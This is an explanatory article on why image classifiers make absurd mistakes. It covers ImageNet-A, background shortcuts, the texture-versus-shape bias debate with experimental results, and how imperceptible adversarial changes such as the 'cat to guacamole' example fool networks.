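The network labelled another dragonfly "banana". Hendrycks and colleagues attributed this to a yellow shovel nearby, which would make it a mistake about colour. To test the idea, they changed only the colours in a photograph that the network had labelled "banana" with high confidence, and the network then labelled it correctly.

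In a series of photographs of a swimming alligator, the network variously labelled the animal a hummingbird, an obelisk, a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. A person watching it swim would have no reason to change their mind between frames.

Some mistakes seem to occur because the network learned to identify a thing from only part of its appearance. It often labeled photographs "sundial" when they showed shadows on the ground, "harvestman" (a long-legged relative of spiders) when they showed thin radiating lines, and "rocking chair" when they showed thick crossed bars.

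The short list of labels makes some answers look worse than they are. Networks often labeled cars and vans "limousine" because neither is among the 200 labels. ImageNet's full list includes the damselfly, a close relative of the dragonfly, but ImageNet-A's list does not. A network that would have made the mild mistake of calling a dragonfly a damselfly must instead choose from labels that are almost all absurd for a dragonfly.

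Hendrycks and colleagues picked the photographs for their difficulty, so the 2% doesn't measure how common such mistakes are. The relative frequencies are also skewed, because the limit of 15 reduces only the counts of common confusions.

However, the filtering used only ResNet-50, so it doesn't explain why other networks failed on the same photographs. DenseNet-121 gets most ordinary pictures right but got only 2% of these right, which shows that the networks of the time shared weaknesses. One likely reason is that they had all learned from the same training pictures.

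### How a pasture becomes part of a cow

Networks can learn to rely on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training pictures but have no necessary link to the object. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of cows, which people usually photograph in green pastures. A network that answers "cow" for green pastures will often be right, even if it has learned little about cows.

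Suppose a training set has 100 pictures of cows, 95 on grass and five on water, and 100 pictures of ducks, 95 on water and five on grass. A rule that answers "cow" for grass and "duck" for water gets 190 of the 200 pictures right, or 95%. Training adjusts the network to reduce its errors, and green and blue are easy to detect, so the network may well learn something close to this rule.

Testing usually doesn't catch the problem. If the test pictures come from the same source, 95% of the cows in them will also be on grass, and the rule will score 95% again. The problem shows up only when the pictures change. The rule misses every cow wading in a river, and it labels an empty meadow "cow".

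Most real networks combine several features, so a shortcut usually influences the answer rather than deciding it alone. In the ImageNet-A candidates, hummingbird feeders often led to the answer "hummingbird", even when no bird was there. Wood led to "nail", snow to "shovel", leafy branches to "capuchin" (a monkey), and dumpsters to "garbage truck". These are sensible guesses about what else might be in the photograph, but they are mistakes because the classifier has to name what is actually there.

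### Swapping the background

The cases above, such as the photograph of a feeder, suggest that backgrounds matter but don't show how much they matter overall. To measure that, researchers have to change the background and keep the object. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this in *Noise or Signal* with nine broad classes from ImageNet: dogs, birds, vehicles, reptiles, carnivores, insects, musical instruments, primates and fish.

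The researchers used a program to cut the object out of each photograph and pasted it onto the background of another. In one version of the test, the new background came from a picture of the same class, so a fish might appear in the water from another fish photograph. In a second version, the background came from a class chosen at random. For a third version, the researchers covered the object with a strip of the surrounding background.

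The difference between the first two versions is the important one. Both involve cutting and pasting, with the same rough edges, so any gap between them comes from having the wrong kind of background. The researchers tested a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet and another trained only on pictures from the nine classes:

| Test pictures | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
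|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The network trained on all of ImageNet was 20 points less accurate on photographs with random backgrounds than on the originals. It lost 14 of those points even when the background came from the right class, so only 6 were due to a misleading background. For the network trained on nine classes, a misleading background lowered accuracy by 14 points. Xiao and colleagues tried to explain this difference between the networks by the number of labels and the number of training pictures, but neither accounted for much of it.

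Guessing among nine classes would be right 11% of the time, so the 43.6% in the last row shows that a network can learn a fair amount about a photograph's subject from the background. When the researchers trained networks on backgrounds alone, most got 40% to 50% right, even on the original photographs.

The same study also tested the worst case, in which the researchers could try many backgrounds on each object and count only the one that worked. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network answer with the background's class. A single insect background made it label 52% of the non-insect objects "insect".

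The network seemed to need the background in about 35% of the original photographs, which it got right even though it got the same objects wrong on random backgrounds. Some of the 35% may be due more to poor cutting and pasting than to the background, because the figure isn't separately corrected for that.

The clearest evidence that dependence on backgrounds comes from the training pictures is an experiment by Xiao and colleagues. They trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, so that the background no longer helped predict the object. On random backgrounds, this network's accuracy was 17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained on the original photographs. When shown only backgrounds, it got only about 15% right. It was somewhat less accurate on ordinary photographs, where the background is a useful clue.

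More accurate networks were also misled less by backgrounds. Among the five trained on all of ImageNet, the least accurate lost 13.6 points of accuracy to misleading backgrounds, while the three most accurate lost between 6 and 9. The more accurate networks were generally also better at classifying images from the background alone, so they improved by making better use of the object, not by ignoring the background.

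Xiao and colleagues showed that networks depend on backgrounds. They suspect that networks do so more than people, but they didn't test people on the same pictures, so the size of any difference is unknown. People also use backgrounds, especially when an object is blurred.

### Cropping the object out

Backgrounds can mislead a classifier more easily in ImageNet-A than in ordinary ImageNet. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) compared pictures of the same classes from both datasets. In ImageNet-A, the objects were often smaller, the surroundings more cluttered, and the settings less usual. For example, stingrays in ImageNet are mostly in water, while some in ImageNet-A are on the shore or in the air.

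They then picked 100 of the pictures at random and applied Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of a picture that contributed most to a network's answer. The network they tested got only 6 of the 100 right. In about 70% of its mistakes, the highlighted area didn't overlap the object at all.

Some of these answers are easier to understand as labels for the background instead of the animal. The network labelled a garter snake on stony ground "stone wall", and a lynx on a wooden bridge "park bench". Both answers are wrong, but they are reasonable descriptions of most of the picture.

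To test whether removing the background would help, the researchers had ten volunteers draw a tight rectangle around the object in each photograph, then ran the networks again on only the area inside. They dropped 127 photographs that either showed several of the listed objects or had the wrong label, including one labeled "ambulance" that contained no ambulance and one labeled "pretzel" that contained no pretzel.

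| Network | Whole photograph | Cropped object |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0% | 25.2% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9% | 34.8% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1% | 49.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.7% | 59.6% |

(AdvProp is a training method that adds adversarial examples to the ordinary pictures.)

The way the photographs were selected explains only a small part of ResNet-50's rise from 0% to 25%. It scored 0% because ImageNet-A includes only photographs that the model had misclassified, so almost any change to them would raise its score a little. But a newly trained ResNet-50 gets only about 2% on the whole photographs, and ResNeXt-101, which was not used in the selection, gained 29 points.

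Cropping also makes the object bigger, because the network enlarges each crop to a standard size. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues ran ResNet-50 on crops at close to the object's original size. It got 16.9% right, compared with 25.2% when the crops were enlarged to the standard size. So about two thirds of the gain from cropping came from removing the surroundings and one third from the larger object.

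Enlarging objects helped most when they were small. Of the 868 objects that filled between about a sixteenth and an eighth of the picture's width or height, ResNet-50 recognised 7.6% at close to the original size and 27.5% at double that size.

A person had to draw the rectangles, and they won't always be available in practice. Li and colleagues therefore also tried object detectors, programs that draw a rectangle around each thing in a picture before naming it. With the same size of input, a detector built on ResNeXt-101 got 22.3% right, compared with 7.4% for ResNeXt-101 alone. The best detector reached 54.0%, compared with 44.7% for the classifier inside it.

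These results mean that the networks had learned enough to recognise the object in many of the photographs, but other things in the picture had more influence on their answers. This explains only some of the errors. Even when the pictures were cropped to the object, ResNet-50 got three quarters of them wrong, and the best network got two fifths wrong.

The effect of background looks larger here than the 6 points in Xiao and colleagues' test, but the pictures were very different. Their objects came from ordinary ImageNet photographs, most of which have an obvious subject. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a network had already got wrong, and a distracting background makes a photograph more likely to be included. Background therefore seems to play a major part in the absurd answers, even though its influence on most answers is modest.

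### What is left without the background

Li and colleagues next built ImageNet-A-Plus, a collection of 3,286 pictures in which background should matter much less. They started from the cropped pictures and removed those with very small objects and those that ResNet-50 could now recognise. They then cropped the original photographs again, this time leaving about as much background as ImageNet pictures of that class usually have.

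Networks still did badly on the cropped photographs. EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp got 49.6% right, up from 35.5% on the uncropped versions. The remaining mistakes looked much like the earlier ones, apart from those caused by the background. ResNet-50 labelled a red fox "flamingo" and a chameleon "lynx", possibly because of their unusual poses. It labelled a butterfly behind gauze "apron", which suggests that texture also played a part.

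The researchers also tested people. They trained four young adults on 600 ordinary pictures, three for each label, but only two then reached the required 90% accuracy on another 200. Those two each classified 600 pictures from ImageNet-A-Plus and got 79.5% and 76.7% right.

That is well above the networks of 2021, but it also shows that not all of these photographs are easy for people. Both people failed on 47 of the 600, and only one was right on another 169. Networks also did worse on the pictures that people found harder. Natural adversarial examples are described as photographs that people recognise without trouble, which is true of most of them but an exaggeration for perhaps a quarter of this set.

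### Mistakes outside the laboratory

Systems in everyday use have made mistakes that look just as absurd. In October 2025, a security system at a school in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a crisp packet as a gun. In 2020, an automatic camera at a football match kept following a linesman's bald head instead of the ball. The same year, an automatic filter rejected a picture of onions as sexual content.

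All three systems had a narrower job than an ImageNet classifier. Each only had to decide whether something was close enough to its target, so anything with roughly the right shape or colour could set it off. A gun detector doesn't need the label "crisp packet", and a camera that tracks a ball doesn't need the label "head". The system that checked the onions could reject them or let them through, but it may have had no way to answer "onion", just as a classifier can't answer "muffin" if muffin isn't on its list.

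People with a clear view would rarely make these mistakes. But the cases became news because they were strange, so they are even more strongly selected than the images in ImageNet-A. They show that such mistakes reach the public and can have consequences, but they don't indicate how often the same systems were right.

AI tools can also mistake poisonous mushrooms for edible ones, as people do. In 2026, a man in the Chinese province of Zhejiang picked wild mushrooms, asked an AI tool whether they were poisonous, and ate them after it said they were not. He ended up in intensive care with kidney failure and muscle breakdown, according to *用AI鉴别毒蘑菇，结果人进了ICU……AI为啥会掉链子？* (2026), an article from the Hangzhou fact-checking service 杭州辟谣.

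The article explains that poisonous and edible mushrooms can look almost identical in a photograph, and that dim light, an awkward angle or a bit of mud may hide the small differences. A photograph also can't show the poison itself. A person who knew mushrooms only from pictures would be unreliable at telling them apart too. The photograph of the dragonfly on the yellow shovel, by contrast, contained everything needed for the right answer.

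The fact-checkers gave one mushroom photograph to several AI tools. Some called the mushroom poisonous, at least one named only its genus, and others explained how to identify it. All added a safety warning. The article also describes a woman in Hong Kong who found an unfamiliar little crab in a dish of cooked seafood, asked an AI tool about it, and threw the whole dish away when the tool identified it as a highly poisonous species.

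## Do classifiers go by texture instead of shape?

Many of the mistakes on ImageNet-A remained after the background was cropped away, including ResNet-50's labelling of the butterfly behind gauze as "apron". A popular explanation is that classifiers recognise things by their texture, such as fur or crumb, and make little use of their outline. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) argued this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (a CNN is a convolutional neural network). Later experiments support part of the explanation but show that the title is too sweeping.

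### A cat in elephant skin

An ordinary photograph of a cat has both a cat's outline and a cat's fur, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the classifier used. Geirhos and colleagues therefore made cue-conflict images, which combine the outline from one photograph with the texture from a photograph of something else. They used style transfer, in which a program adjusts a new picture until a trained convolutional network's responses to it meet two conditions. To preserve the outline, the responses at each position have to resemble those to the first photograph. To reproduce the texture, the pattern of which filters respond together, regardless of position, has to resemble the pattern for the second.

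The best-known example is a picture with the outline of a tabby cat and the skin of an elephant, which people still see as a cat. ResNet-50 labelled the original cat photograph "tabby cat" with 71% confidence. It labelled the combined picture "Indian elephant" with 64% confidence, followed by "indri" (a lemur) and "black swan". All other labels, including those for cats, together received only about 0.1%.

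The researchers made 1,280 of these pictures from 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures. Of the 16 broad categories they used, five are animals (bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant), the rest are objects such as bottles and trucks, and none is a food. The texture for an animal was typically a close-up of its skin or fur. For a manufactured object, it was often many copies side by side, such as rows of bottles.

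People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds, followed by visual noise, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The researchers asked them to choose the category they saw and told them that no answer was right or wrong. The study's nine experiments included 97 people. Four networks classified the same pictures, and the researchers converted the ImageNet labels to the 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

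| Observer | Answers that followed shape | Answers that followed texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The same study included simpler tests with black silhouettes and line drawings, which have almost no texture. The networks did much worse than people on both. But they had trained only on photographs, so they may have done worse just because these images look so different from photographs. The researchers gave more weight to the cue-conflict images because those are closer to photographs.

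### What the percentage leaves out

The middle column of the table is the shape bias, which is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a classifier gets 100 cue-conflict images. Its answer matches the outline for 20 of them, the texture for 60, and neither for the other 20. The last 20 answers don't count, so its shape bias is 20 / (20 + 60) = 25%.

Many answers match neither the shape nor the texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) repeated the test in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their ResNet-50 gave the shape answer for 11.7% of the pictures, the texture answer for 48.4%, and some other answer for the remaining 40%. Its shape bias, the share of shape answers among the shape and texture answers, was 19.5%. Geirhos and colleagues themselves noted that many of the pictures seemed hard for both people and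 networks.

The ratio also doesn't show how often a model recognises either the shape or the texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that gets the shape right in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% with one that gets 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%. A model's shape bias can therefore go up just because it has become worse at recognising textures.

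The list of allowed answers affects the results here too. With all of ImageNet's labels available, the convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues tested identified the shape correctly in 4% of the cue-conflict images, on average, and the texture in 21%. When the test counted only a preselected set of labels, the figures rose to 20% and 30%. Based on these averages, the same networks had a shape bias of 16% with the full list and 40% with the short one on the same pictures.

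### Recognising objects from small patches

If texture is enough to identify most objects, a classifier should be able to do without outlines. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced classifiers of this kind, called BagNets. A BagNet is a version of ResNet-50 that processes each small patch of a picture separately. It scores every label for every patch, averages the scores over all the patches, and applies a softmax to the averages. The average doesn't depend on the order of the patches, so a BagNet can't use their arrangement. For example, a picture of five loose wheels would give it more evidence of a bicycle than a picture of a complete bicycle would.

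A BagNet using patches of 33 by 33 pixels, each about 2% of the picture's area, had the correct label among its top five in 87.6% of cases. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, it did so in 80.5%, about as often as AlexNet. An ordinary ResNet-50 does so in 92.9%. So a classifier can achieve most of ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without any information about how the parts of an object fit together.

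This doesn't prove that ordinary networks work the same way. To find out, Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs to remove overall shapes while keeping textures. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found the task far harder. But the scrambling program preserves statistics of a network's filter responses, which makes the test easier for VGG-16 than for people. Brendel and Bethge also found that VGG-16 combined little information from parts of the picture more than 30 pixels apart, and that deeper, more accurate networks combined more.

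A small patch can also contain more than texture. The patches that gave BagNets the most evidence for "flamingo" showed beaks, which are small shapes. For "tench", a large fish, the patches often showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers like to hold up their catch for a photograph.

Some of the mistakes do look like confusions of texture. A BagNet and VGG-16 both misclassified a photograph containing a green blanket whose texture, according to Brendel and Bethge, resembled guacamole. Both also labelled a cleaver "Granny Smith", apparently because the edges of some sliced cucumber looked like those of a green apple.

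### How training produces the bias

If networks rely on texture because it helps them label ImageNet photographs, they should rely on it less when it doesn't help. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which mostly preserved the outlines but made the texture useless for predicting the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the same design trained on ordinary photographs. The design therefore doesn't force a network to go by texture.

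Training only on the repainted pictures lowered top-1 accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both kinds, then on ordinary photographs alone, raised it to 76.7%.

Hermann and colleagues tested more directly whether networks learn texture more easily than shape. They trained networks on pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, to classify them by shape in some runs and by texture in others. One set showed large letters made of small copies of another letter, so a perfect score was possible either way. The networks learned shape at least as well as texture, which suggested that the preference for texture came from something in the usual training on ImageNet.

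Random cropping was one cause of the bias towards texture. In standard training, the network is given a random part of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of it, enlarged to full size. Such a crop often cuts off most of a dog's outline but still contains plenty of fur. When the researchers used crops from the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%.

They also suspected that ImageNet's photographs are too uniform, since most photographs in such collections have good lighting and people see things under much more varied conditions. They therefore altered some of the training pictures at random and added further changes step by step:

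| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| With colour changes, blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Also with crops of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Also with more frequent alterations and longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

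Shape answers more than tripled, so the higher shape bias didn't come only from fewer texture answers. However, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.5 points.

A more elaborate version of the idea imitates how eyesight develops. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) began training with blurred, low-contrast, weakly coloured pictures and gradually improved them, following measurements of human vision from birth to age 25. On a collection of 1.5 million pictures, this raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 34% to as much as 90%, about the level of a four-year-old child. Settings that favoured accuracy gave a shape bias of 70% and made the network 2 percentage points more accurate than standard training did. Contrast mattered most. In a balanced version of the training, gradually improving contrast alone gave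 a shape bias of 73%, while gradually reducing blur alone gave 41%.

A stronger shape bias can help a classifier with some images but make it worse at identifying dog breeds. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, compared a standard network with one whose filters cover a wider area by sampling points further apart, which makes it rely more on shape. They retrained only the final layer of each network on six small image datasets. The shape-biased network was 3 percentage points more accurate on sketches and 2 points more accurate on silhouettes. On dog breeds, it was 45.0% accurate, compared with 71.5% for the standard network.

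Another method, which takes less computation, spaces out the sampling in the pooling steps of a trained network and leaves its filters as they are. With this change, accuracy on dog breeds fell to 58.7%. Part of that loss may come from changing a network without retraining its filters, since accuracy on sketches also fell slightly. But the much larger loss on dogs makes sense if texture is good evidence of breed. Many breeds have similar outlines and different coats, so a network that learns to tell coats apart will get many more of ImageNet's dogs right.

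### Does texture explain the absurd answers?

None of these experiments directly shows that texture causes mistakes on unaltered photographs. In *Err on the Side of Texture*, Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) tried to make that connection with their Texture Association Value, a measure of how strongly a classifier associates a texture with a label.

They gave classifiers 362,880 artificial pictures of 56 textures, such as "striped" and "fluffy", and counted the labels that came back. The value for a texture t and a label b is

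TAV = P(b given t) × P(t given b) × C(t) × C(b)

If 600 of 1,000 striped pictures get the label "zebra", and 750 texture pictures of all kinds get that label, then P(b given t) is 600/1,000 = 0.6, P(t given b) is 600/750 = 0.8, and their product is 0.48. The other two factors measure concentration as 1 minus the entropy, a standard measure of spread. They lower the value if striped pictures get many different labels, or if the pictures labeled "zebra" have many different textures.

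To identify the texture in a real photograph, the researchers compare the classifier's confidences in all 1,000 labels with each texture's 1,000 association values and choose the texture whose values are most similar. In ImageNet-A, over 90% of the photographs had a texture other than the usual one for their true label. In up to 60%, the texture was usual for the classifier's wrong answer but not for the true label. Hoak and colleagues concluded that misleading textures explain natural adversarial examples.

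This method is flawed because it infers the texture from the classifier's own answer. If a classifier labels a dragonfly "honeycomb" with 95% confidence, the method will tend to pick whichever texture is most strongly associated with "honeycomb", even if the real cause of the mistake was a yellow shovel or a distracting background. The usual texture for "dragonfly" comes from ordinary photographs, most of which the classifier labels correctly, so it will nearly always differ from the texture inferred for the mistake.

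The 90% figure means little, as a rough calculation shows. If the labels were spread evenly over the 56 textures, a wrong label chosen at random would share its usual texture with the true label about once in 56 times. The textures would then differ in about 98% of mistakes, even if texture played no part in them.

The same problem affects another of their results, that classifiers are far more accurate on ordinary photographs that have the usual texture for the labeled object. A correct answer from the classifier makes the method more likely to find that texture.

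Hoak and colleagues checked the method against people. Ten graduate students each looked at 200 photographs and chose the best match from four textures, one picked by the method and three at random. They agreed with the method 61% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Agreement was over 90% for "hairy" and "fluffy" but only 13% for "cobwebbed". For several coiled snakes, people chose "swirly" and the method chose "flecked", which describes the scales.

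So the method detects something people can see. But the photographs in this check came from ordinary ImageNet, where the classifier is mostly right. If it correctly recognises a furry dog, the method will probably report a furry texture, and people will agree. The doubt is about photographs the classifier gets wrong, such as those in ImageNet-A, which the check didn't include. A better test would ask people to name the textures in those photographs, or change the textures and see whether the classifier's answers change.

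Their results on textures alone don't have this problem. More than 25,000 of the artificial pictures, about 7%, got a label with close to 100% confidence although they showed no object. So a texture alone can produce a confident answer, but this doesn't establish how often it does so in real photographs.

### Removing one feature at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the whole account and raises three main objections to the cue-conflict test. First, style transfer carries over colours and bits of outline along with the texture. Second, it spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, which favours texture in any network that adds up evidence from across the picture. Third, the icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

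The researchers weakened one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy was left, instead of setting features against each other. They used 800 photographs from the same 16 categories and replaced the icons with written names. Twenty people saw each picture for 0.2 seconds. To disrupt overall shape, the researchers cut the picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the squares. A 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to grey.

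The table gives accuracy after each change as a share of accuracy on the original pictures:

| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
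| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

(CLIP, like Meta's Perception Encoder, learns by matching pictures with captions.)

Breaking up local shapes reduced performance the most in every row. Each shuffled square still contains its original texture, so a classifier that went only by texture should have lost much less performance. Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. This fits the BagNet patches that showed beaks and fingers.

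However, the changes weren't equally strong. By the researchers' measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture in the pictures, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. They also acknowledge that shuffling creates false edges where the squares meet. The experiment therefore can't establish that shape matters more to a network than texture.

A safer test compares how the same change to images affects people and networks. When texture was reduced, ResNet-50 with basic training lost 20% of its accuracy and people lost 2%, so the network depended on texture more than people did. The loss was 13% for ResNet-50 with modern training and 5% for CLIP.

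Kim and colleagues found another weakness in the original test when they asked 88 people to name either the shape or the texture in pictures. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, people's answers for cue-conflict images scored 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture. Some people in the original experiment may have answered by shape because they couldn't identify the texture. In one of the original study's control experiments, people told to ignore the shape and identify the texture still showed a shape bias of about 70%.

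Kim and colleagues built a new test that shows shape and texture in separate pictures. It has ten categories with distinctive shapes, such as the hourglass, and ten with distinctive textures, such as the strawberry. A model scores 1 for a picture if it ranks the correct label first among all labels, 1/2 if second, and 1/100 if hundredth. Texture made up 49% of ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 77% on cue-conflict images.

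The two figures don't necessarily contradict each other. The new test measures how well a network can use each feature when no other feature conflicts with it. A network could use shape and texture equally well and still follow texture when the two conflict.

### Larger models and models that use language

The low shape biases come mostly from convolutional networks of the 2010s. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports a shape bias of 87% for a vision transformer with 22 billion weights, compared with 96% for people. The transformer had trained on about 4 billion pictures and then on ImageNet. Its design alone probably doesn't explain the result, since the much smaller vision transformer in Burgert and colleagues' table did about as well as a ResNet-50 with modern training.

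Vision-language models fall in between. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) showed these models cue-conflict images and asked which of the 16 categories fitted best. The models' shape biases ranged from 53% to 74%. Most scored higher than CLIP's figure of about 60%, although many of them use CLIP's image encoder. The language model must therefore affect how the whole system weighs shape and texture.

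Shape bias also depended on the wording of the question. Different instructions moved one model's shape bias between 49% and 72%, with little effect on how often it named either the shape or the texture. Such a model therefore has no single shape-bias figure, and the published figures are for models as old as GPT-4V.

Language can also have an effect during training. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), classifiers trained with guidance from language relied less on texture and more on shape than standard ones in a small cue-conflict test. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) found that models that learn to generate pictures classified by shape more often than traditional convolutional networks, but that results varied widely between categories. An average over aeroplanes, clocks and bears may therefore poorly predict how a model classifies dogs.

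### Back to the chihuahua and the muffin

Zack's grids can't show whether a classifier relies on texture or shape. The chihuahua and the muffin match in colour, in their fine-grained texture and in the layout of their dark spots, so we can't tell which of these caused a mistake between them. The cue-conflict test works only because its pictures separate shape from texture.

A stronger shape bias might not help much, since the layout of the dark spots is part of the resemblance. Fur and crumb look different up close, so a classifier sensitive to fine texture could have an advantage over a person who relies on the eyes and nose, although much of that texture is lost in a small thumbnail. Such an advantage would fit Yao's result that every service recognised every dog, but nobody outside the companies knows which features those services used.

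In the other grids, a duckling and a plantain share a colour and a curved outline, while a sheepdog and a mop share long, pale strands. If texture alone causes any of these confusions, it is most likely the one between the sheepdog and the mop, which doesn't involve food.

The texture explanation is still conjecture for animals and food. The 16 categories in the cue-conflict test include dogs but no food, and Burgert and Gavrikov and their colleagues used the same categories. Kim and colleagues' test includes strawberries but doesn't pair them with similar-looking animals. The guacamole-like blanket case involves food but no animal. Colour has slightly better support as an explanation, because Hendrycks and colleagues corrected a "banana" answer by changing only the colours, though only in one photograph.

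For Zack's pairs, researchers have tested only whether models can tell the two apart and, for vision-language models, whether putting the images in a grid causes errors. Burgert and colleagues' method would be easy to apply to "puppy or bagel", since ImageNet has labels for both. Researchers could remove the colour, smooth the texture or shuffle squares of the image, and count how many puppies the classifier mislabels as bagels after each change.

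## How can a change that nobody notices turn a cat into guacamole?

Unlike errors caused by colour, texture, shape or background, the most famous case of an animal mistaken for food came from a change that people could not see. Labsix, a small group of researchers, most of them at MIT, reported it in a 2017 post, *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects*. They altered a photograph of a tabby cat so slightly that it still looked like an ordinary cat, but Inception v3, a convolutional network from Google, labelled it "guacamole".

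The group also printed two solid objects in colour. Inception v3 labelled a turtle "rifle" and a baseball "espresso", although only the pattern of colours on their surfaces was unusual. The trick worked even against backgrounds that should have helped the network, such as water behind the turtle and a baseball mitt around the ball.

### Why guacamole?

The researchers chose the wrong answer they wanted and then altered the picture until the network gave it. Anish Athalye, a member of the group, explains the method in *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*. He says he chose "guacamole" arbitrarily from the 1,000 labels. The group picked "rifle" and "espresso" at random. In a similar demonstration from 2017, OpenAI altered a picture of a tabby cat so that a network labeled it "desktop computer".

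The same method would have produced "mop" or "garbage truck", so the case doesn't show that cats resemble food to a neural network.

If researchers push a picture away from its correct label without choosing a new one, the mistakes are often dull. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* that a classifier may just confuse one breed of sled dog with another. To get more interesting mistakes, they aimed for the label to which the network gave the lowest probability, which could turn a dog into an aeroplane. Much of the absurdity in famous adversarial examples therefore comes from the researchers' choice of target label.

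### Adjusting the picture instead of the network

Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower the penalty for wrong labels. To make the network label a cat as guacamole, researchers leave the weights alone and change the image's pixels slightly, to lower the penalty for the label "guacamole."

The gradient shows whether slightly raising or lowering each colour value in the picture would increase the confidence in "guacamole", and how strongly. The program changes all the values a little in those directions, calculates the gradient again for the new picture, and repeats. After each round, it pulls back any value that has moved too far from the original. In Athalye's example, the limit was 2 units on the scale from 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to notice.

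Athalye's program printed the penalty as it went along. Since the penalty is the negative logarithm of the confidence, the confidence is exp(−penalty):

| Step | Penalty for "guacamole" | Confidence in "guacamole" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.189 | 1.5% |
| 20 | 0.580 | 56% |
| 30 | 0.032 | 97% |
| 100 | 0.009 | 99% |

Most of the change came between steps 10 and 30. By the end, the network assigned a probability close to 1 to a label that someone had picked arbitrarily.

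### How tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers a simple explanation for how changes too small to see can have such a large effect. A picture contains a very large number of values, and the changes to all of them can push the system's output in the same direction.

The simplest kind of classifier, a weighted sum, shows how this works. Inception v3 takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 268,203 values in all. Suppose a simple classifier takes the same pictures, and its score for "tabby cat" minus its score for "guacamole" is a weighted sum of those values, with every weight either +0.0001 or −0.0001. For one photograph, "tabby cat" leads by 10 points, which corresponds to near certainty.

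Now lower every value that has a positive weight by 2 and raise every value that has a negative weight by 2. Each change takes only 0.0002 off the cat's lead, but together they take off

268,203 × 0.0001 × 2 = 53.6

and "guacamole" is now ahead by 43.6 points. In a picture with only four values, the same changes would have altered the lead by 0.0008.

Random changes of the same size would typically move the lead by only about 0.1 points, roughly a five-hundredth as much, because about half would favour the cat and half the guacamole. This is why a classifier can correctly classify a grainy photograph and still misclassify one that looks clean.

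If a picture has n values, each value can change by up to ε, and the weights have an average size of m, then the score can change by up to ε × m × n. Larger pictures therefore allow larger changes in the score, even though ε stays the same.

Goodfellow and colleagues showed this effect in a simple classifier of this kind that told handwritten 3s from 7s. It got 1.6% of ordinary digits wrong. They then made each pixel lighter or darker by a quarter of the range from black to white, choosing whichever direction pushed the classifier toward the wrong answer, and it got 99% wrong. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

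Deep networks are more complicated than a weighted sum. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the explanation still applies because designers build these networks from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train, which leaves them close enough to a weighted sum. As evidence, the researchers showed that a single step along the gradient, the best possible attack on a truly linear classifier, also fooled several kinds of network.

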